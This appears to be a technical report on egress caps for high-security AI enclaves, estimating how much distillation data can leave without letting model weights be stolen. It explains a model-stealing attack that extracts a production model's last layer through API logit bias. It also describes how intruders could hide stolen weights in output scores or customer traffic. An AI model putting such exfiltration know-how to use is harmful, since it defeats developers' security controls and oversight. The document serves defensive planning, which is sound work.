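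Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, proved that a loss computed on a rescaled list depends only on the ratios between the tokens kept, so it doesn't correct a student that gives too much probability to the rest of the vocabulary. In their test, the teacher gave 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside its top 256, a student trained on the full distribution gave them 4.7%, and a student trained on the truncated list gave them 7.8%. They found that this had a real practical effect, but a smaller one than the choice of teacher and student. They also cite a study of tool use in which the kept tokens held 99.99% of the probability but left out some tokens that decided what the model did.

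Other forms of compression may shrink the lists as effectively as sampling. *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports a 560-fold reduction in experiments with GPT-2 and Llama models, and the results were at least as good as those of standard distillation. At that ratio, 256 kilobytes would become about 460 bytes.

### Hidden states and the last layer

A developer can keep the teacher's exact distribution by storing the final hidden state instead of every logit. The final hidden state is a list of a few thousand numbers that the model computes from the preceding text just before it computes the logits. The last layer multiplies these numbers by a large matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, so anyone who has the hidden state and the matrix can recompute every logit. For the open model Qwen3-8B, Khanbayov and Kurban count 8,192 bytes for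 the hidden state and 303,872 for the full set of logits.

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses this method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how its developers store the teachers' hidden states and rebuild the logits during the student's training. With a hidden state the size of Qwen3-8B's, the options compare as follows:

| Sent for each token | Bytes | For 1 billion tokens | Time under the reference cap |
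|---|---|---|---|
| All 128,000 logits | 256,000 | 256 TB | 256 years |
| Final hidden state | 8,192 | 8.2 TB | 8 years |
| 256 likeliest tokens | 1,280 | 1.3 TB | 15 months |
| 100 likeliest tokens | 500 | 500 GB | 6 months |
| 12 sampled tokens | 36 | 36 GB | 13 days |
| Text | 4 | 4 GB | 1.5 days |

If the student trains outside the enclave, hidden states are useful only if the matrix that converts them to logits leaves too, and that matrix is part of the weights. Sending full logits instead doesn't protect the matrix, because the logits reveal it.

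The logits contain far fewer independent numbers than their count suggests. For example, in a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, each list of four logits is a mixture of the same two columns of the matrix, in proportions set by the hidden state. Someone who collects a few lists can see that they all lie in the same plane, which reveals that the hidden state has two numbers. The plane also reveals the matrix, except for an unknown change of coordinates. For a real model, the collector needs slightly more lists than there are numbers in the hidden state, usually a few thousand.

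Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models through their APIs, the interfaces that customers' programs use to query them. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to push a few tokens at a time into the top five, read off their probabilities, subtracted the bias, and repeated this until they had covered every token.

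"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the full last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The attack also found the hidden state size of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI confirmed the results. The paper estimates that extracting those models' last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but this was not attempted.

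OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested defenses such as removing the bias setting, refusing requests that combine it with probabilities, or adding noise to the logits. Many APIs for closed models now don't expose logits at all, according to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026).

A cap would not stop this kind of disclosure. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 and a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, the necessary logits come to about 2.1 GB, less than a day's traffic under the reference cap. But the attack recovers only the last layer, which can't be run on its own. In such a model that layer has about 1 billion parameters, or 0.1% of the reference model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. Sampled counts should also reveal much less than exact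 logits, because rounding to fiftieths acts as heavy noise.

### When the teacher grades the student's text

A student that learns only from a teacher's text sees only the situations the teacher gets into. When it later makes a mistake the teacher would never make, its training contains no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it, token by token. It usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of *p* and *q* and weights each token by how often the student writes it. For a token the student has written, the penalty is

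ln *q* − ln *p*

If student A writes "gravel", the penalty is ln(0.20 / 0.01), or about 3.0. If it writes "cereal", the penalty is −1.1, which is a reward. The student's probability is already known outside the enclave, so the teacher only has to return one number per token, ln *p*. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) uses this version to avoid the overhead of moving full distributions. At two bytes per score, the outbound traffic is half the size of the text.

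*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, shows how a teacher model scored a student model's wrong answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student solved it as a pure arithmetic problem and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, would have indicated only that the answer was wrong.

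Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 400,000 prompts with solutions written by another model. This brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more written solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, although this relies on extrapolating a trend. The best results came with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, a finished model the same size as the student, so the experiment is weak evidence about learning from a much larger model.

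The company set out to replicate results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which had reached 74.4% on the same test using on-policy distillation and 1,800 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6%. Xiaomi and Z.ai have since adopted on-policy distillation for their MiMo and GLM-5 models.

The computation figures also allow a rough estimate of the traffic. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on one. Thinking Machines Lab puts the teacher's share at 8.4 × 10^19 operations, counted as if the teacher had 32 billion parameters, so the teacher read about 1.3 billion tokens. Its scores would come to 2.6 GB, about one day's traffic under the reference cap. Matching that improvement with written solutions would have taken about 31 billion more tokens of text, or 125 GB, which would take about 46 days to send under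 the same cap.

The small flow of scores doesn't entirely replace the text, because on-policy distillation can strengthen only what the student already writes at least occasionally. Thinking Machines Lab therefore relied on earlier training to introduce new material. By the same estimate, the solutions to the first 400,000 prompts came to about 8 billion tokens, or 32 GB, which equals 12 days of traffic.

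One score per token may also be too little for the most demanding uses. DeepSeek's developers used on-policy distillation to merge more than ten specialised teachers into one student. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the single-score method gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable, so the developers compared the full distributions and stored hidden states to keep this manageable. At 8,192 bytes per token, the hidden states for 1.3 billion tokens would total 10.6 TB and take more than ten years to leave under the reference cap. Full-distribution training is therefore practical only if the student trains in the same enclave as its teachers. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps one score for most tokens and a longer list of scores at selected positions.

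On-policy distillation needs traffic in both directions, unlike a one-time export of text. The student changes with every step, so each step it has to generate new text and send it in for the teacher to score. In the Thinking Machines Lab example, each of the 150 steps would send about 35 MB of text in and 17 MB of scores out. At the reference cap's average rate, the scores for one step would take about nine minutes to leave, which slows training but doesn't prevent it. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* also tests a version that records the student's text once and saves the teacher's scores for it, so training doesn't need a live teacher.

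The return path lets the wider network send any text to the teacher, and an intruder might be able to enter the enclave through the software that receives it. Stolen weights are also easier to hide in scores than in prose, because an intruder can overwrite the last few bits of each number without making it look odd. If the intruder could use a quarter of the outgoing bits instead of a tenth, copying the reference weights would take four years instead of ten.

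## Can bulk teacher outputs pass a cap tight enough to protect the weights?

Under the reference cap of 2.7 GB a day, a post-training set or a small student model can leave the enclave within a week. A large pretraining corpus can't leave within a year, and neither can a large collection of logits, because each takes up more space than the weights. The table puts four jobs through the reference case, then shows what happens if the company raises the cap until each job takes a month:

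| Job | Size | Time under the reference cap | Cap needed to send it in 30 days | Time to copy the weights under that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus of 1 trillion tokens | 4 TB | 4 years | 133 GB a day | 7.5 days |
| 256 logits for each of 1 billion tokens | 1.3 TB | 15 months | 43 GB a day | 23 days |
| Post-training set of 4 billion tokens | 16 GB | 6 days | 0.53 GB a day | 5 years |
| Finished student, 8 billion parameters at 8 bits | 8 GB | 3 days | 0.27 GB a day | 10 years |

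To send the corpus in a month, the company would have to set the cap at about 49 times the reference value, and a thief would then need about a week to copy the weights instead of a year. If the defender has a 1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of success rises from under 3% to about 93%. Allowing more time for the job helps only in proportion:

time to copy the weights = time allowed for the job × size of the weights ÷ size of the job

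Any line that carries a 4 TB corpus out of the cluster could carry the 1 TB of weights four times in the same period, whatever its speed. A larger model eases the problem because the cap can be higher while the weights still take a year to leave. With 5 TB of weights, the cap would be 13.7 GB a day, and the corpus would leave in about ten months.

The two small jobs fit easily under the reference cap, but a company will want to repeat them. The cap allows 1 TB a year, which is enough for 62 post-training sets of this size or the training data for 125 student models, if nothing else uses the line.

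### Customer traffic

A company that serves the public from the enclave must fit far more output under its cap. Roy Rinberg, the lead author of *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day, which is as much as the reference weights and 365 times the reference cap. He scaled this up from the traffic of OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models. His inputs were a trillion tokens a day at two bytes each, half of them output, with OpenAI four times as busy. Those inputs give about 4 TB a day, not 1 TB.

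Official figures also point to several terabytes a day. OpenAI (2025) reported that its API handled 6 billion tokens a minute, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported more than 15 billion, or 21.6 trillion a day. Neither figure separates the tokens customers send from those the models write. If a tenth are output, which is a guess based on OpenRouter's traffic, the API was sending out about 8.6 TB of text a day in March, excluding ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* gives Google's total in October 2025 as 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 17 TB of output a day on the same assumptions.

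These totals cover many models and many data centres. One estimate made in reply to Rinberg's allows for this and puts both the daily output of each data centre and the size of the weights at 1 to 10 TB. A cap sized for that traffic would delay a thief by between a few hours and ten days. Spreading the traffic over more sites doesn't help against a thief who controls all of them, because each site holds the same weights and he can take a different piece from each.

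Stolen data could be hidden in any large permitted flow, but checking outputs against the model reduces how much can be hidden. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* estimates that, with about 1 TB of traffic a day, such checks would increase the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from one day to over 200.

The draft SL5 standard prohibits external connections, which rules out customer traffic. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where much of a model's value comes from internal work. Training data for other models could be one of the largest flows across the boundary there, and the laboratory has several ways to reduce that flow or reroute it.

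### Training the student inside the enclave

If the student trains in the same enclave as its teacher, the 4 TB corpus stays inside and only the finished student leaves. At 8 GB, the student is one five-hundredth the size of the corpus. Thiergart and colleagues advise moving data-intensive systems into the enclave, and this is one way to do so.

The saving shrinks as the student grows. A student with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each is 70 GB and takes 26 days to leave under the reference cap, while one with 400 billion takes nearly five months. Developers also test a model many times before they finish it, and sending ten intermediate versions of the 8 GB student to outside machines for testing would take a month.

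The main drawbacks of training the student inside the enclave are slower research and a more complex enclave. Developers change their training code often, and in an SL5 enclave they would have to test and sign every change before running it. The student would also occupy chips with special security features, and those chips would all have to be in one building because the standard confines each enclave to a single facility. Web pages and other outside data can enter without using up the egress cap, but the company must first hold them in isolation while software and human reviewers look for material planted to corrupt a model.

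Training the student inside the enclave also creates a second set of weights that may need protection. A cap that would make exfiltrating the teacher take a year would let the 8 GB student out in three days. Thiergart and colleagues leave it to each organisation to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered models". If the student were covered, a year's delay would require a cap of about 22 MB a day, or 5.5 million tokens. Few enclaves could do useful work within that limit. Training the student inside is therefore a good way to deal with the size of the corpus only if the company is willing to let the student's weights leave.

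### Sending less of what the teacher writes

Thiergart and colleagues also suggest processing the outputs before they leave. Their examples include removing a model's reasoning traces from its answers, combining many results into one, extracting only the necessary information, and sending out high-level experiment plans for less capable models to carry out.

Some of these greatly reduce the size of the transfer. If a teacher writes 11,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer for each problem, removing the reasoning cuts the transfer by a factor of 12. A 16 GB set of such solutions shrinks to 1.3 GB, about half of what the reference cap allows in a day. A 5,000-token plan takes up 20 KB, so about 137,000 plans could leave each day under the same cap. Aggregated outputs, such as the web page quality scores NVIDIA used to train its classifiers, can be even smaller.

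These savings work better for customers' answers and research results than for training data. A customer rarely needs the reasoning trace, but a student model learns to reason from the steps as well as the conclusion, so the traces may be the most valuable part of the set. Filtering out bad samples avoids this problem, but it usually shrinks the data by a factor of about one to three, and the trillion-token corpus would have to shrink 49-fold to leave in a month under the reference cap.

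### Lossless compression

Lossless compression can save more than filtering, and it preserves every word. Ordinary programs such as gzip reduce most text to about a third of its size, which would bring the trillion-token corpus down to 1.3 TB and its transfer time to 16 months. A language model compresses the corpus much further because it can predict most of what another model writes.

The technique is called arithmetic coding. The sender inside the enclave and the receiver outside hold the same small model, ideally one that anyone can download. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the small model's probabilities. If the model gives "porridge" 0.60 and "cereal" 0.30, "porridge" gets the interval from 0 to 0.60 and "cereal" the interval from 0.60 to 0.90. If the text continues with "cereal", the sender keeps only that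 interval and divides it the same way for the following token, repeating until the text ends. The sender then transmits one number from the final interval. The receiver runs the same model and recovers each token by checking which interval contains the number.

A token to which the small model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to send. "Porridge" takes 0.7 bits, "cereal" takes 1.7, and an unexpected word with a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6. Fewer bits are needed when the small model predicts the large one more accurately.

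*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* measures this with Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers sorted the conversations by topic and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to a model's weights, for each of ten topics. Mistral alone compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size. Adding the adapter for the right topic lowered this to 0.09, and adapters for the wrong topics averaged 0.13. In practice the sender has to guess the topic. A program given only the user's prompt guessed right 55% of the time, and using the adapters it chose gave a ratio of 0.10. Programming conversations improved the most, from 0.28 to 0.10.

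These ratios are relative to about 15 bits per token, the length of a token's number in Mistral's vocabulary. Plain text takes up about 32 bits per token, so a ratio of 0.09, or 1.35 bits per token, is about one twenty-fourth of the plain text. Applied to the trillion-token corpus, the measured rates give:

| Form of the text | Bits per token | Size of the corpus | Time under the reference cap |
|---|---|---|---|
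| Plain text | 32 | 4 TB | 4 years |
| gzip | 11 | 1.3 TB | 16 months |
| Arithmetic coding, Mistral alone | 2.7 | 340 GB | 4 months |
| Arithmetic coding, matching adapter | 1.35 | 170 GB | 2 months |
| Short rewrite, then arithmetic coding | 0.6 | 73 GB | 4 weeks |

The two middle rates come from chatbot conversations and the last one from mathematics and programming, so a real corpus could compress better or worse. Still, compression makes the largest job's corpus smaller than the weights, so the company can choose a cap that lets the corpus out while still delaying a thief. If the company could wait a year for the corpus, a cap of about 460 MB a day would be enough, and copying the weights at that rate would take nearly six years. A thief who compressed the weights would shorten that time.

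The drawback is computing time, because the receiver has to run the small model one token at a time, as if it were writing the text. At the speeds Niklaus and colleagues give for teacher models, a trillion tokens would take about 30,000 GPU-hours at 1.7 billion parameters and about 880,000 at 70 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model would presumably fall in between.

Arithmetic coding is also fragile. Sender and receiver must compute exactly the same probabilities, but two machines running the same model often differ in the last decimal places. One difference can make the receiver decode a wrong token, which changes the context for every later token and garbles the rest. Identical hardware and software can prevent this. The researchers also tried restarting the code at intervals, so that an error ruins only one block, but they consider the problem unsolved. A training set should tolerate such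 errors better than live conversations, because the receiver can detect a damaged block with a checksum and drop it.

### Lossy compression

Training data doesn't have to arrive word for word, so a company could also have the teacher shorten its text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests this with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's largest model of that generation, on 90 competition mathematics problems and 257 simple programming tasks. The researchers asked Opus to rewrite each solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough to infer the correct answer, then compressed the rewrites with arithmetic coding.

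On the mathematics problems, the rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals. The total saving was smaller than that suggests, because rewriting removes phrases the small model predicts easily ("Step 1", "Therefore") and keeps those it predicts poorly. The ratio fell from 0.073 for ordinary solutions to 0.039 for rewrites, and to 0.034 when the most compressible of ten candidates was kept. This selection changed accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the researchers did not measure clarity, completeness or how well the text teaches, which matter a great deal in training data. A small model outside could expand the short versions again, but the added explanations would come from that model rather than the teacher.

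The third method, which gives the paper its title, sends no text. A small model outside the enclave, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them with ten bits, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions never have to leave the enclave, because a copy of Haiku running alongside Opus can generate the same questions. Ten bits are 0.0006 to 0.0037 times the size of a full answer from Opus. For the roughly 330,000 samples in a 16 GB post-training set, the bits would total about 400 KB.

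The researchers measured how often Haiku went on to solve problems that it had failed and a larger model had solved. The rates were 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones, although the 72% comes from only 12 problems. They also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, so that no information came from Opus:

| Benchmark | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
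|---|---|---|
| Primary-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Competition algebra (MATH) | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Competition geometry (MATH) | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Simple Python programs (MBPP) | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 10.8% | 6.9% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from Haiku checking its own work. The ten bits from Opus add about nine points in geometry, one to four points on three of the other benchmarks, and nothing in algebra or on AIME. In 31% of the successful cases, every answer from Opus was "yes". The main experiment also favored the method by giving Opus the correct answer before it replied. A company using the method to write new training data would often have no answer key.

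The failures all occur because the method relies on Haiku to choose the right questions. On one algebra problem, Haiku asked about every step of a solution that had the wrong starting point, and Opus confirmed them all. On programming tasks, it asked about type hints and error handling instead of the bug in its code. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought small and inconsistent gains, but letting Opus write the questions helped on some of the harder benchmarks.

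The method can correct a small model that nearly has the answer, but it can't transfer a long proof or a body of facts the small model lacks. The lossless rates are a safer basis for planning the size of a training set, and the method's compression ratios shouldn't be used for that until somebody shows that students learn as much from Haiku's corrected answers as from Opus's own text.

### Drives, quotas and teachers outside the enclave

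A corpus that is still too large for the line can leave on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues require for such transfers. One 4 TB drive can hold the trillion-token corpus, and sending one such drive a day would move about 1,460 times as much data as the reference cap allows.

Encryption protects the data if someone steals the drive in transit, but it doesn't stop an insider from writing the weights to the drive, which could hold four copies of the reference weights. Keeping the weights in therefore depends on inspecting the drive's contents before encryption, using people or software the company has to trust. One advantage of drives over a fast network connection is that they leave one at a time, so guards can count them and two people can sign for each. The standard already calls for two people to authorize critical operations on covered models, and a company could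 extend that rule to bulk exports.

The physical-media rule is a bigger problem for training that runs at several sites, because the standard also forbids network links between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that such sites might exchange updates once a day on drives, but they leave open whether this would work. A finished corpus has to leave the cluster only once, so a few days' delay hardly matters.

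The company could also keep the cap for everyday traffic and grant each bulk job its own quota. Suppose everyday traffic needs only 0.5 GB a day, or 183 GB a year. That leaves about 817 GB of a 1 TB yearly total for bulk jobs, which the company can send at any speed. A 16 GB post-training set could go out in minutes instead of six days, and a thief who hijacked the whole transfer would get 1.6% of the weights. If the meter enforces the yearly total and nobody can quietly grant extra quotas, this protects the weights as well as a flat daily cap does, because a thief who hijacked every transfer would still need a year to take them.

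Quotas make small jobs faster, but they don't solve the problem of the uncompressed corpus. A 4 TB quota is enough for four copies of the weights, so the company would again depend on inspecting the contents. There is also no agreed figure for the cap. *Open Questions*, the SL5 standard's list of unsettled points, still includes the bandwidth thresholds.

Running the teacher outside the enclave avoids the transfer completely. The standard allows this for lower-risk models, and a teacher there can generate as much as its machines allow without using the cap. Small teachers rewrite web pages well, so quality on that task suffers little or not at all. On hard reasoning problems, the company loses whatever the guarded model can do that the outside one can't.

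A company can also divide the work, with the guarded model writing plans, examples or corrections and the outside model producing most of the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a similar layered system for answering users, in which more capable models have tighter output limits. As the paper notes, this helps only if more capable models are more dangerous. If the outside model is also dangerous enough to need a strict limit, its output faces the same problem as the guarded model's. A company would need to examine that possibility especially carefully if it had trained the outside model on the guarded model's output.

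Measured against the four jobs, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Effect on outbound data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the student inside | 4 TB becomes 8 GB | More software and computing in the enclave, and student weights to guard |
| Remove reasoning traces | 16 GB becomes 1.3 GB in the example | The student loses the steps |
| Lossless compression | 4 TB becomes about 170 GB | Computing time and decoding errors |
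| Physical media | The line carries nothing | The company must inspect every drive |
| Quotas for bulk jobs | Same total, sent faster | No help for jobs larger than the weights |
| Teacher outside | No bulk transfer from the enclave | Weaker text on hard tasks |

A company could combine several of these approaches. It could train its most data-hungry students inside the cluster, have an outside teacher rewrite its web pages, and send only compressed post-training sets out of the cluster. The guarded model's necessary output might then be a few gigabytes a week, well under the reference cap. The corpus is an obstacle mainly for a company that wants its best model to write all the text and the student to train somewhere else.

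### Jobs that suit a one-way line

A data diode is a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. An outward diode with a limited speed would enforce the cap and prevent anyone outside from sending commands into the enclave over that line. It works for any job that needs no reply from the receiver.

Finished datasets meet that condition. The seed documents can arrive beforehand by a separate route, and once the teacher has written and filtered the text, the enclave only has to send it. The same applies to saved logits and student weights. Without a return path, the receiver can't report a damaged file, so the sender should add error-correcting data or send everything twice. Sending a 16 GB dataset twice takes 12 days under the reference cap.

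On-policy distillation doesn't suit a one-way line unless the student trains inside the cluster, because the teacher needs the student's new text at every step. A version that records the student's text only once still needs one transfer in each direction.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a compromise for its question-and-answer method, in which the small model's questions enter through an inward diode with no speed limit and the answers leave through a separate, tightly limited path. Opus's side then doesn't need to simulate Haiku exactly. The same layout would work for on-policy distillation, whose scores are small. It keeps the limit on stolen data but gives up the protection of a strictly one-way line, because outsiders can send the enclave whatever they like.

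### Private adapters on public models

All of this assumes that the guarded weights are large. Some companies take a model that anyone can download and train a private LoRA adapter for it, so the adapter is the only secret. LoRA represents the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million numbers, as the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together, the thin matrices have 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many as the large one. At that ratio, an adapter for a model of 7 billion parameters has about 55 million numbers and takes up 110 MB at 16 bits each.

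Such an adapter could leave under the reference cap in about an hour. To delay its theft for a year, the cap would have to be 300 KB a day, or about 75,000 tokens, which is less than the text of a short book. A small office would easily exceed that cap. Based on the habits of about 20 colleagues in AI safety research, Rinberg estimates that a team using AI models and coding agents sends out about 5 GB a week, or 0.7 GB a day. He puts typical adapters at 10 to 200 MB, so one could leave in 20 minutes to 7 hours at that rate.

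Compression doesn't make a cap workable here. Even if the team's text shrank by the factor of 24 measured for chatbot conversations, it would still total about 30 MB a day, so four days of it could hold a 110 MB adapter. The outputs are larger than the secret, a case in which the SL5 standard calls for controls other than a cap.

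## How little teacher output is enough to pass on a capability?

A few megabytes of a teacher's text can be enough if the student model already has most of the knowledge it needs. In 2025, training on 1,000 worked solutions nearly doubled an open model's score on competition mathematics. A file of that size would take about 11 minutes to leave the cluster at the reference cap. Teaching a skill the student has no grounding in probably takes far more data, but few experiments have measured how much more.

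### From 800,000 samples to 1,000

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. In January 2025, the paper *DeepSeek-R1* reported fine-tuning six open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples. Roughly three quarters of the samples were reasoning problems with full traces. The student models had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

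On the 30 problems of AIME'24, the student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5% and the one with 32 billion scored 72.6%. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8%. The developers also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored only 47.0%. For a model of that size, distillation from a strong teacher worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

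At an assumed 5,000 tokens per sample, the 800,000 samples would contain 4 billion tokens and take up 16 GB. This is the post-training set in the reference case, and it takes six days to leave the cluster. Fewer samples may be enough. Hugging Face's *open-r1*, a public project to reproduce DeepSeek's work, trained a 7-billion-parameter student on about 350,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, and that student scored within a couple of points of DeepSeek's own on AIME'24. At the same assumed length, those traces would take up 7 GB.

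Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues went much further in *s1* (2025). They gathered about 59,000 questions, most of them mathematical, and had a Google reasoning model write a trace and an answer for each. They cut the set to 1,000 by removing badly formatted examples, dropping questions that either of two open models could already solve, and sampling from the rest across many subjects, favoring long traces. Training the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters), took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

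| Training set | Estimated size | AIME'24 score | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7% | 8 |
| 1,000 examples chosen at random | 20 MB | 36.7% | 11 |
| 1,000 selected examples | 20 MB | 50.0% | 15 |
| All 59,000 examples | 1.2 GB | 53.3% | 16 |

The sizes again assume 5,000 tokens per example. Adding the other 58,000 examples made the file 59 times larger and helped the student solve one more problem. Muennighoff and colleagues helped the student trained on the selected set solve two more problems, without extra data, by adding the word "Wait" to its text when it was about to stop reasoning. This made it continue and often check its work, which raised its score to 56.7%.

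The test has only thirty problems, so a difference of one or two could easily be luck. The improvement from 8 to 15 is less likely to be luck, and the student also improved on a set of 500 mathematics problems and on graduate-level science questions.

These scores were impressive in early 2025 but soon became ordinary. Later that year, the Qwen team's on-policy student scored 74.4% with only 8 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for DeepSeek's student. By 2026, some small specialised models could match much larger ones within a narrow field. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) report in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* that their company CTGT's version of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 83.6% on a test of financial reasoning. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, scored 81.9% at the same limited reasoning budget and cost 160 times as much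 per query. The comparison probably favours the smaller model, because CTGT sells models to financial firms and the limited budget may handicap a model that normally reasons at length.

### What the student already knows

Twenty megabytes of text is too little to teach a model mathematics from scratch. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student had already met a great deal of reasoning in its pretraining data, and that the 1,000 examples mainly got it to use what it had learned. Its developers had trained it on trillions of tokens before the experiment, and at 8 bits per parameter it took up 32 GB, 1,600 times the size of the 1,000 examples.

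DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. All six students learned from the same samples, but the 32-billion-parameter student solved two and a half times as many problems as the smallest. If the samples had supplied the whole ability, their scores should have been closer. However, a larger student can also learn more from the same text.

Yu and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained students based on OpenAI's open models with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large Chinese model, as the teacher, and compared this with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The self-distilled student scored the same as the one with the stronger teacher, so on that task the teacher's text added no measurable ability, and the improvement must have come from the training procedure. The control in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, where Haiku improved by answering its own questions, supports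 the same conclusion.

A student that already nearly has a skill can also learn from very few problems. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student by on-policy distillation on a single mathematics prompt. In each of 20 training steps, the student wrote 256 attempts, 5,120 in all, and the teacher scored every token. The student came close to the teacher's level on AIME'24, although training on one prompt so many times would normally make a model memorise the answer. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens and each score took two bytes, the scores would total about 51 MB, or 27 minutes of traffic under the reference cap.

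These experiments all used mathematics or finance, where the student's pretraining data would have covered the basics, so they aren't evidence that 20 MB can teach a model an unfamiliar field. They suggest that the amount of output a student needs depends on the student as well as the teacher, and that it will fall as freely available models improve. A company that sets its cap this year therefore can't assume that the same volume of text will be as harmless next year.

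### Whether the reasoning has to leave as well

In the earlier example, removing the reasoning traces made a post-training set 12 times smaller, so it matters how much capability a student loses when trained without them.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measures the loss for agents that operate websites. The students learned from recordings of a teacher's sessions, in which blocks of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters. The researchers trained one student on the full recordings and others on versions with the reasoning shortened or removed, then tested them all on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites:

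| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full | 41.5% |
| Removed | 33.6% |
| Cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8% |

Removing the reasoning reduced the student's successes by about a fifth. Cutting each block short was worse than removing it, probably because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through. A company that wants to save bytes would do better to drop whole traces or have the teacher write shorter ones than to cut text at a fixed length, which wastes traffic and harms the student.

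The same researchers also gave the teacher a larger reasoning budget, and the student trained on the resulting traces scored only 24.4%. The larger budget had not made the visible traces longer, and the researchers suspect that the teacher did more of its thinking in hidden steps and wrote out only summaries. If so, two files of the same size from the same teacher can differ greatly in what a student learns from them, depending on how much of its reasoning the teacher writes out.

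The strongest commercial models show customers only a summary of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much this affects the transfer of cyber skills. The study addressed the concern that a student model could learn from a teacher model's harmless work on programming and defensive security, then apply the same skills to attacks.

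OpenAI started every training run from the same pretrained student, so earlier training could not explain a difference in results. In the baseline, the student learned from what users normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's exchanges with its tools. In the comparison, it had the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The study therefore measured how much capability exact traces pass on beyond what the visible outputs teach.

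The fullest press account of the results is OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After the first round of fine-tuning, the students trained on exact traces usually did better than those trained on summaries. After further training, they stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the students trained on summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning and the computation as inference budget, the amount a student may use while solving a task. It reports that the advantage of exact traces persisted at "higher inference budgets", which could mean several budgets, whereas OKDiario reports it only at the highest.

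According to OKDiario, OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The reversal at lower budgets limits this conclusion. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length, which helps only when it has enough budget to finish. Attackers with plenty of computing power would have that budget, so the highest budget may be the most relevant one for judging danger. Neither press account gives scores or the number of samples, so it is hard to tell how large an advantage the exact traces gave the student.

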